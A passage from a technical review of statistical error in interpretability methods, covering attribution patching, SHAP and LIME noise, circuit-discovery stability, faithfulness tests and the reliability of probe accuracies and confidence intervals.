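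But blending the inputs changes every component at once, so as m grows, EAP-IG does not converge to the effect of patching one connection. Hanna and colleagues' results fit this. On all six tasks, EAP-IG's scores correlated better with exact patching than EAP's did, and always above 0.8, but its total error was hardly smaller. It ranked the full set of connections less accurately than EAP, and did better mainly among the top 50 or so, which matter most for building a circuit.

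### How closely the scores match exact patching

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters. They worried mostly about false negatives, because a researcher can catch false positives by patching the top-scoring components exactly but will never check components that scored near zero. Saturated attention caused many of the false negatives. The researchers largely fixed this problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

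Other misses occurred when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.9 through later layers, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 5%, the estimated total falls to 0.005. To reduce these misses, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. They also patch random subsets of the low-scoring components and compute an upper confidence limit on the largest effect they could have missed.

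Their estimator has another bias because they define a component's importance as the absolute value of its average effect but estimate it by averaging absolute values. A component with an effect of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half has an importance of 0 by the definition and 1 by the estimator, however many prompts the study uses. They chose this estimator so that effects with opposite signs would not cancel out and hide a component.

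More recent comparisons have found large errors. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. The mean absolute error over the five components with the largest true effects was 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. It was 15% to 22% on the two-name task (IOI) and 42% to 69% on factual recall, so the task seems to matter more than the model. But the corruptions also differed between these tasks. The IOI prompts swapped names, while the factual prompts received a random token, which may have changed the activations more.

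In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network's response after the patch. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function carried almost no information about the error, and corrections based only on that curvature made the estimates worse.

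They therefore compute the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion for the whole network, which takes one more backward pass. Adding this term lowered the error on IOI in GPT-2 from 18% to 12%, and splitting the patch into five steps lowered it to 3%. On the same task in Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. On factual recall in that model, five steps lowered the error only from 69% to 64%, and ten steps of integrated gradients along each head's own path gave the same reduction. Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so either the response is extremely abrupt or something other than curvature makes the estimate differ from the exact effect.

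A large ratio of the quadratic term to the first-order estimate also suggests a large approximation error. The ratio is about 4 in the saturating example above. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those with errors above 50%, but nearly two thirds of the flagged components were false alarms.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of component. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, correlated attribution patching with exact patching on 100 IOI prompts in eight models, including these four:

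| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Relevance patching takes as much compute as attribution patching but treats some of the network's nonlinear factors as constants in the backward pass. For the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) of GPT-2 large, it raised the correlation with the true effects from 0.01 to 0.96. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, the correlation reached only 0.55 to 0.62. These correlations also can't reveal a constant bias, since scores that were all half the true effects would correlate with them perfectly.

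*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) shows that the errors in attribution patching are mostly systematic. The method's error for a given component tends to be in the same direction across prompts, so averaging over prompts does not remove most of it. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error.

Errors that recur are also predictable, so a few exact measurements can correct them:

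corrected mean = mean score over all prompts + mean of (exact effect − score) over the measured prompts

This estimate is unbiased if the researcher picks the measured prompts at random. Suppose that effects and scores both have a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. With exact measurements on 40 prompts and scores on 1,000 others, the standard error is √(0.5²/1000 + 0.1²/40), or 0.022. Averaging only the 40 exact effects gives a standard error of 0.079.

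A correction of this kind reduced the error of average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall in two models, but raised it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues had made their exact measurements on components with large scores instead of choosing components at random, and they think this selection biased the correction.

### Seed noise in SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for scoring input features such as words, run the model on many altered copies of the input and need no gradients. The copies are usually chosen at random, so a rerun with a new seed gives different scores even when the model is deterministic.

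SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the words of a prompt one at a time in a random order. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word arrives, over all possible orders. Twenty words have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so one common estimator samples K of them and averages the changes. If the changes have a standard deviation of s, then

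Monte Carlo standard error = s/√K

With s = 0.3 and K = 100 orders, the standard error is 0.03. If two words have true values of 0.12 and 0.10 and their errors are independent, about a third of runs will rank them incorrectly. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take 3,600 orders.

Pairing each sampled word order with its reverse often needs fewer model evaluations for the same accuracy. Every other word comes before the word being scored in exactly one of the two orders. If words interact only in pairs, averaging the two orders therefore counts half of each interaction, which gives the exact Shapley value. When comparing two models, using the same orders for both removes much of the noise from the difference in their scores. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but does not reduce the error.

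SHAP usually fills in absent features with values from a set of background examples, and sampling those examples introduces a second source of error. If the set has 50 examples, sampling more feature orderings makes the scores converge on the exact values for those 50, not for the population they came from.

LIME deletes random sets of words, gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original, and fits a linear model to the outputs. The coefficients are the scores. If each word is present in half the copies, a coefficient has a standard error of roughly 2σ/√n, where σ is the typical misfit of the linear model and n is the effective number of copies:

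n = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If 100 of 1,000 copies have a weight of 1 and the other 900 have a weight of 0.01, the effective sample size n is only 119.

Using more perturbed copies of the prompt does not remove the error LIME makes by approximating a nonlinear model with a linear one. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two particular words are both present, and 0 otherwise. With equal weights and unlimited copies, LIME gives each word a score of 0.5, and its linear model predicts 0.75 for the full prompt instead of 1. This gap of 0.25 is systematic error, so changing the random seed does not affect it.

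### Disagreement between methods

Exact scores from two methods can also disagree, and both can be correct, because the methods measure different quantities. If the output is 1 when *either* of two words is present and 0 otherwise, deleting one word from a prompt that contains both changes nothing, so deletion gives each word a score of 0. Their Shapley values are 0.5 each.

Approximation methods sometimes disagree widely. In GPT-2 large, MLP scores from attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with scores from exact patching, while those from relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956. The two approximations can therefore correlate with each other at no more than about 0.30. In this case, exact patching provides a reference, and relevance patching is closer to it.

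Researchers also disagree about which effect attribution scores should approximate. Attention weights sum to one, so removing one by ablation makes the others grow, which hides its effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) found this masking on every input it tested and modifies the gradient to approximate the effect of removing several weights together. Zhang and Wang compared the modified scores with the effects of patching single components and found them significantly less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They note that this result does not count against the method's intended use, finding connections that jointly sustain a behaviour.

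The ranking of methods can also depend on the baseline. In the image experiment described earlier, plain integrated gradients scored well below one of its variants when the baseline was black (0.16 against 0.25), but slightly above it when the baseline was blurred (0.30 against 0.29).

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that attribution methods satisfying the usual axioms, including completeness, tend to produce similar scores. Agreement between two such methods is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it may reflect shared assumptions rather than independent findings about the network.

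### Randomising the weights

For images, researchers often display attribution scores as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. One test replaced the trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. Another trained a network on shuffled labels. A map that hardly changes cannot help explain the trained network, however sensible it looks. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. This kind of error is systematic, so averaging more maps would not reduce it.

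Two replies argue that the result depends on the set-up. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the images themselves affect the outcome. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects and networks trained to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed the test in this setting, because it highlighted the relevant object in the trained network and produced a visibly different map in the random one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results also depend on how the researcher randomises the weights. It partly supports the original test, however, since all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the maps fell close to zero once the last layer was randomised.

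The replies weaken the case against guided backpropagation more than they weaken the case for testing. A method that fails on one set of images may not fail on others. Passing is weak evidence that a method is accurate, because its map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even exact scores may not support the conclusions people draw from them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues prove theorems about this problem for methods that are complete, in the sense above, and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

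Let models A and B each take a single feature x, where A computes x and B computes 3x − 2x². Both give 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so any complete method has to give the feature a score of 1 in both. Yet raising x slightly above 1 increases A's output and decreases B's, so a user cannot predict the direction of the change from the score. If the method is also linear, the same problem arises in models that add up many such functions.

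In their main theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for moderately rich classes of models, these scores alone do not guarantee that a user can predict how the model responds to a changed input better than by random guessing. The same is true when the scores are used to find a change that would reverse a decision or to identify features the model should not be relying on. The theorem does not apply to very simple models, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the methods still mislead with significant probability in that case.

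The theorem limits what the scores can guarantee, but it does not show that they are usually wrong for networks people train. It allows for exceptions under strong assumptions about the training algorithm or the data, and how often real networks satisfy such assumptions remains open. It also does not cover methods that aren't complete, such as the plain gradient, which at x = 1 is +1 for A and −1 for B and correctly predicts the effect of a small change. A user can also run the model on the changed input.

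When two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models may rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can then be faithful to each model, stable across the models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. A researcher who wants a stable ranking has to leave such features tied or accept that the ranking will be wrong about some of the models.

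## Stability of circuits built from component scores

To build a circuit from attribution scores, a researcher typically scores every connection between two components (an edge) on every prompt, averages each edge's scores over the dataset, and keeps the edges whose averages are largest in absolute value. Each edge is either kept or dropped, so a slight error in its score can change the circuit. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by the usual count, and the circuits in this section contain from one to several thousand of them.

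### A cutoff among near-ties

Suppose a researcher wants a circuit of three edges, and the four strongest edges, A, B, C and D, have true mean effects of 1.00, 0.80, 0.51 and 0.50 logits. Each effect varies across prompts with a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.5, so 100 independent prompts give each mean a standard error of 5%. The circuit always includes A and B. C and D differ by only 0.01, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.036 if their errors are independent, so D ranks above C in about 39% of studies. Two studies would therefore agree on the circuit only about half the time, even though both measured every effect with a standard error of only 5%. Ranking C and D correctly 95% of the time would take roughly 3,500 prompts.

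The usual measure of agreement between circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

The circuits {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} share two of their four distinct edges, so their Jaccard index J is 0.5. J makes the overlap look smaller than a plain percentage does, since two circuits of equal size with J = 0.5 have two thirds of their edges in common. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) puts chance agreement at only 0.003 for two random 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small.

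### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured this kind of instability in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, a variance analysis of EAP-IG. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them instruction-tuned. The tasks were the two-name task (IOI), subject–verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model must complete "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year.

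Their argument starts with the spread of edge effects across prompts. In GPT-2 small, exact effects had the CV of about 0.5 mentioned earlier, and the approximate scores from edge attribution patching (EAP) often had a CV above 1. (The text gives the task as IOI, but the caption of the main plot gives Greater-Than. An appendix repeats the measurement on IOI, so the caption is probably right.)

An average can still be reliable despite this spread. With 100 independent prompts, a CV of 0.5 gave a standard error of only 5% of the mean in the toy example, and a CV of 1.5 would give 15%. An edge whose mean score is close to zero can also have a very large CV without ever coming near the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit. Whether an edge stays on the same side of the cutoff depends on its standard error relative to its distance from the cutoff, and the CV contains only part of that information.

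Méloux and colleagues tested the stability of circuits directly by repeating circuit discovery on 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts, on newly generated datasets, and on paraphrased prompts. They compared the resulting circuits in pairs and measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which a circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. They did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so the published paraphrase averages cover five combinations of model and task, while the bootstrap and new-data averages cover eight. The table adds averages over the five combinations common to all three.

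| | Bootstrap | New data | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Jaccard index, as published | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Mean Jaccard index, five shared combinations | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Mean circuit error, as published | 0.440 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Mean circuit error, five shared combinations | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Nearly all of the apparent halving of circuit error under paraphrasing, relative to new data, comes from leaving out the agreement task, on which the Llama circuits did badly. Overlap under the bootstrap is even lower on the shared combinations, so the mix of tasks does not explain why it is low. The full average is higher partly because it includes GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, where every circuit consisted of the same single edge and the Jaccard index was 1.

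The gap in overlap between the bootstrap and new data is odd, because resampling is supposed to imitate drawing new data. On IOI, the bootstrap circuits for the two Llama models disagreed with the full model on 66% and 69% of prompts, while the circuits from new data disagreed on 15% and 22%. Circuits built from the original dataset without resampling had errors of 65% and 69%, so the original and generated datasets seem to differ in some important way, perhaps in size or wording. The comparison cannot separate that difference from the effect of resampling. The figure of 0.561 still describes real instability on the original data, but it is weak evidence that bootstrapping is a harsher test than collecting new prompts.

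Some of the instability comes from the scoring formula. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found with each set. EAP-IG multiplies its averaged gradient by the total change in activation, while their alternative, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by the change during that step. In their experiments, CEAP's circuits overlapped across prompt sets at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as accurate.

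### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and varied the EAP variant, the way of averaging scores, and the replacement value. For the instruction-tuned Llama on IOI, one circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.071 with the median circuit. The two circuits were small, with 9 and 6 edges, so this index means they shared one of 14 distinct edges. Five of the seven settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges, and each disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts. Nobody would accept such circuits as explanations, so their instability is weak evidence about the stability of good ones.

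For GPT-2 small on IOI, one setting gave a 5-edge circuit and another a 20-edge circuit. Their errors were nearly the same, at 10% and 11%, but they shared only one edge (a Jaccard index of 0.042). When the researchers varied several settings at once, the 330 circuits found in GPT-2 small came from the same small part of the network but differed in which edges they included. Together they used only 464 of the 32,491 edges, and just seven of those edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

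The selection rule increases the disagreement. The procedure starts with the 30 highest-scoring edges and adds more, up to 2,000, until a path connects input to output. A small change in one score can complete a path earlier or later, so the size of the circuit can change sharply. On IOI, circuits for the base Llama model ranged from 5 to 448 edges depending on the settings.

Mahale ran a much larger version of this experiment on GPT-2 small and IOI, with a preregistered analysis plan. The study tested 15,840 combinations of seven choices, including the discovery method, the replacement value, the metric, the size threshold and the sample of prompts, using only options from published software. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The mean Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits was 0.14, and the median was 0.04.

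Those two figures overstate the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. The Jaccard index of a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit is at most 0.001, even if the larger contains the smaller. Given the sizes Mahale reports, the mean could have been at most about 0.29, even if all circuits of the same size had been identical and every larger circuit had contained every smaller one.

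Mahale's other measure handles this problem better. It uses a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour happens and how many components it involves. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers (41% of circuits), and the next most common placed it in the late layers (28%). Statements from two randomly chosen circuits differed 73% of the time. When the circuits were the same size and only the layers were compared, the statements differed 27% of the time, against 38% for random circuits. So the circuits contain information about location, but two analysts who made defensible choices and ended up with circuits of the same size would still disagree about the location more than a quarter of the time.

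The choice of metric mattered most. Fixing it reduced overall disagreement from 73% to 59%, while fixing the sample of prompts reduced it by only 0.1 percentage points. These results come from one model and one task, but they suggest a bootstrap over prompts can miss most of the uncertainty in a published circuit.

### Faithfulness scores

Researchers usually defend a circuit by showing that it reproduces the model's behaviour. They run the clean prompt but hold every edge outside the circuit at its value from the corrupted prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is the normalised effect from activation patching, with the circuit's score in place of the patched one. In the earlier example, the model's lead for the right name was 3.4 logits on the clean prompt and −3.0 on the corrupted one. A circuit that achieves a lead of 2.1 on its own has a faithfulness of (2.1 + 3.0)/(3.4 + 3.0), or 0.80.

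This score depends on all the choices involved in patching. Miller and colleagues compared the protocols of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. On the IOI circuit, replacing individual edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Using activations from single corrupted prompts instead of averages lowered it, as did making replacements at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. The original researchers had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions. When tested in that form, the circuit had a median score well above 100%, meaning that it alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

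The choice of protocol can also distort the evaluation of discovery methods. Three automated methods had apparently failed to recover the known circuits of two small compiled transformers. Miller and colleagues noticed that the reference circuits were defined using zero ablation, while the methods replaced activations with those from other prompts or approximated doing so. Once they defined the reference circuits using the same kind of replacement and scored individual edges throughout, all three methods recovered them perfectly.

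A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on which edges the evaluation keeps. Some evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with keeping only the selected edges and found that the looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. If a paper reports a short list of edges but tests the larger set, its faithfulness score applies to the larger circuit, not the one it reports.

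Averages also hide large differences between prompts, though extreme scores on single prompts often come from near-zero denominators, as with normalised patching effects. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. But the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on prompts with small denominators than on others.

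### Testing a circuit as a hypothesis

A faithfulness of 87% has no obvious pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with statistical tests of what an ideal circuit should do:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
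- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researcher has added to the circuit.

Shi and colleagues applied their three tests to six published circuits. The two from compiled transformers, whose true circuits are known, passed all three tests. Of the two from toy transformers, a circuit for repeating earlier text passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The two from GPT-2 small, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits, failed all three tests. Removing about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit, or about half from the Greater-Than circuit, caused little loss of faithfulness.

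The null hypothesis in these tests is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes when the data don't show a departure from the ideal. A small dataset makes passing easier, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw. Failures are therefore more informative than passes. But with enough prompts, almost any approximate circuit will fail an exact test of independence, so a failure alone doesn't show how bad the circuit is.

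Two less strict tests compare a circuit with random circuits. In the first, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary. The second tests whether a circuit is necessary. Removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when activations from corrupted prompts replaced the original ones. Zero ablation did not have this effect, and Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit by.

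### When several circuits fit

Instability can come from using too few prompts or from having interchangeable edges, and these causes call for different remedies. In the toy example, C has a larger effect than D, and enough prompts would show it. If either edge worked equally well, the choice between them would not be identifiable, however many prompts were used.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found competing circuits and interpretations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The networks computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and many of their subnetworks computed it perfectly on their own. The paper calls explanations incompatible if they share a goal and a way of simplifying the network but propose different computations or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Since XOR has only four possible inputs, sampling error did not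 contribute to these results.

Larger models seem to behave similarly, at least when only the inputs change. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence, and the sequences used words from different frequency bands. The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but edges found in only one band also helped on the others. In the four larger models, a core of edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The test could have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy, but it did detect a real difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules.

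Mahale found the opposite on IOI. Pairs of circuits agreed about as often as their accuracies alone would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Even circuits that were right on 95% of prompts tended to fail on different prompts. The results may conflict because the two studies varied different things. Makou and colleagues kept one discovery method and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method and included many circuits that performed poorly. Low edge overlap is compatible with either result, so it is not enough to determine whether two circuits compute the same thing.

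A third possibility is that the model uses different circuits for different sentences. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt and compared them. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common, and they saw similar template effects on IOI and Greater-Than. Averaging scores over all templates then estimates a mixture that may not match how the model handles any particular sentence. The overlap of 0.80 under paraphrase may be consistent with this, because an average over a similar mix of wordings could be stable while the circuits for individual wordings differ. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since a task can be worded in endless ways.

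### Voting on edges

When some edges vary between runs, Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the edges found in most runs. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a guarantee. They delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p, run any discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They include a component in the circuit if its estimated chance of selection is above a threshold τ, such as 95%, with high confidence. They exclude it if its chance of being left out is that high, and otherwise they abstain. In the toy example, the method would include A and B and abstain on C and D.

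Anani and colleagues prove that, with 99.9% confidence, the decisions on which the method does not abstain stay the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

Their default for image models, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, gives r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. They report values of r up to 59, but by this formula, r = 59 requires deleting about 99% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset.

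In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits also matched EAP-IG's best accuracy with 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. These reductions may be slightly overstated, because the researchers tuned p and τ for each task and reported the best configuration. Reusing computations between runs kept the total time to about 2.4 times that of a single run.

The guarantee covers changes in the data under one fixed method, but not changes in the metric or the replacement value, which mattered far more than the prompt sample in Mahale's study. Voting could also produce a stable but incomplete circuit when two edges are interchangeable. If the behaviour needs either C or D, and each is selected half the time, the method abstains on both. The equal accuracy on GPT-2 small suggests this was not a serious problem there.

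*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides a different kind of guarantee, using software that proves properties of neural networks. Its circuits provably match the model over continuous ranges of inputs and replacement values, and they meet formal definitions of minimality. Within these ranges, this removes sampling error, including error from the choice of replacement value, which voting does not reduce. But Anani and colleagues note that the approach relies on exact verification, which restricts it to small models and simple image datasets.

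## Probe accuracies

Probing tests whether a classifier can read a given property from a model's activations, which is a narrower question than those studied in circuit analysis. Researchers usually report the result as a percentage, and its meaning depends on how they labelled, sampled and split the data.

### From labels to a held-out score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether GPT-2 small distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The researcher collects 600 requests, labels each one, and records the residual stream at the last token in one layer, a vector x of 768 numbers. The researcher then randomly splits the requests into a training set and a test set of 300 each, and fits a logistic regression on the training set. This regression is the probe. It gives each coordinate of x a weight and predicts "harmful" when w·x + b is above zero. With the weights fixed, the probe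 classifies the test requests. If it gets 270 of the 300 right, its held-out accuracy is 90%.

The measured accuracy estimates how accurate this fitted probe would be on new requests from the same source, labelled in the same way. A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a more flexible probe might find it. Even when the score is high, the model may not use the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on tasks that either did or did not require a grammatical property, such as verb tense. Probes for the property scored about the same in both cases.

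### Fitting random labels

Training accuracy is uninformative for a linear probe with 769 parameters and 300 training requests. Each request gives one equation, w·x + b = 1 or −1, and 300 equations in 769 unknowns have an exact solution if the points are in general position (roughly, no coincidental alignments among them). If the researcher replaced the labels with coin flips, the probe could still get 100% on the training set, but it would average 50% on the test set. Even with 1,538 training points, the probe could perfectly fit half of all possible labellings.

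A probe should be judged only by its accuracy on held-out data. Shrinking a probe's weights or compressing its input reduces overfitting. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compressed 2,048-dimensional activations to 16 dimensions before fitting, using only the training data to compute the compression.

### Problems with the test set

A held-out score is too high if near-copies of training prompts end up in the test set, a problem called leakage. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) probed models for signs that their answers about scientists were correct. It scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). One probe scored 0.765, 0.681 and 0.713 in three models when all questions about a person were kept together in either the training set or the test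 set. Splitting the questions at random raised the scores to 0.904, 0.867 and 0.863. Random splitting raised a second method's scores by at most 0.026, so the size of the error depends on the probe.

Leakage can also lower a score. The dataset in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance, because each test prompt resembled a training prompt with the opposite label. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 56%. Duplicates can be hard to see in the text. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) traced leakage to short or templated responses whose averaged activations were nearly or exactly identical.

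The remedy is to keep related prompts on the same side of the train-test split. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) does this for sentences with the same template context, including pairs that differ only in a demographic word. Grouping sometimes makes little difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), grouped and ordinary splits agreed to within 0.003 AUROC in all five models. The right split also depends on what the accuracy is meant to estimate. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, points out that if a classifier will only run on texts by people already in the dataset, it may legitimately learn their quirks.

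Class imbalance can make plain accuracy look impressive. Kazei's refusal probe had to distinguish 402 wrong answers from 147 refusals, so always guessing "wrong answer" would score 73%. Kazei therefore also reports the average of the accuracies on the two classes (0.874) and the AUROC (0.944). AUROC doesn't depend on the class ratio, so it doesn't show how a probe's usefulness changes with that ratio. If a monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, 90% of its alarms are correct on a balanced test set, but only about 8% are correct when one request in a hundred is harmful.

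Random errors in the test labels pull measured accuracy towards 50%. With 10% of labels wrong, a probe that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. Such error rates are realistic. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with 13%. Systematic errors can instead raise the score, because the probe learns to reproduce them.

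Correct labels can also correlate with an irrelevant property of the data. In a dataset of human and AI writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a single SAE feature separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.82. The feature fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. A random split preserves such correlations, so a probe that relies on them can still score well on held-out data.

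Accuracy sometimes falls when the test distribution changes. In one study, a feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English prompts, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a dataset whose safe prompts contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). The AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93 on held-out types of XSTest prompt, but 0.67 to 0.84 on another dataset, OR-Bench. The threshold for flagging a prompt transferred even less well. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

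### Intervals for accuracy and AUROC

For n independent test items and an accuracy of p, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The binomial standard error of a probe's accuracy on 300 test items is 2.9 percentage points at 50% accuracy and 1.7 points at 90%. It is calculated for a fixed probe, so it doesn't include the variation that a different training set would cause.

Reporting only the best of several layers adds selection error. If 12 layers contain no information and their scores are independent, the best of them will still average about 54.7% on 300 items, because the largest of 12 normal draws averages 1.63 standard errors above the mean. Scores from neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together, so the inflation is usually smaller. Still, Kazei warns that a lead of a couple of percentage points can arise this way when the best of 29 layers is compared with the best of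 four baselines. Tsatsos avoids the problem by choosing the layer using only the training data.

The textbook 95% interval, p ± 1.96 SE, is called the Wald interval. Anglin simulated classifiers with known accuracy and counted how often various intervals contained the true value. At a true accuracy of 95% and 20 test items, the Wald interval contained the true value only 66% of the time, as did the percentile bootstrap interval, which takes the middle 95% of the resampled scores. With 10 items, the Wald interval contained it 40% of the time and the bootstrap interval 38%.

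Wald and bootstrap intervals fail on small test sets mainly because an accurate classifier often gets every item right. A classifier with 95% accuracy gets all 20 items right in about 36% of samples, and all 10 right in about 60%. The Wald formula then gives a standard error of zero, and every bootstrap sample is perfect too, so both intervals run from 100% to 100% and miss the true accuracy.

Anglin recommends the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two right and two wrong answers to the data before applying the Wald formula. For 20 right answers out of 20, the interval is 81% to 100%. Its coverage never fell below 92.5% in the simulations with independent texts. For scores without a simple formula, adding one success and one failure before bootstrapping worked about as well. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* provides software for Bayesian alternatives. At 90% accuracy, a 95% Agresti–Coull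 interval of ±5 points requires 145 test items, and one of ±2.5 points requires 562.

The precision of an AUROC depends mostly on the rarer class. With n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, a probe that knows nothing has a standard error of

SE = √((n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12 n₁n₀))

which is 0.033 for 150 examples of each class and 0.056 for 30 and 270. Above chance, researchers usually bootstrap. Tsatsos resampled the OR-Bench prompts within each class, for example. But if a probe separates a small test set perfectly, every resample has an AUROC of 1, and the interval again has no width.

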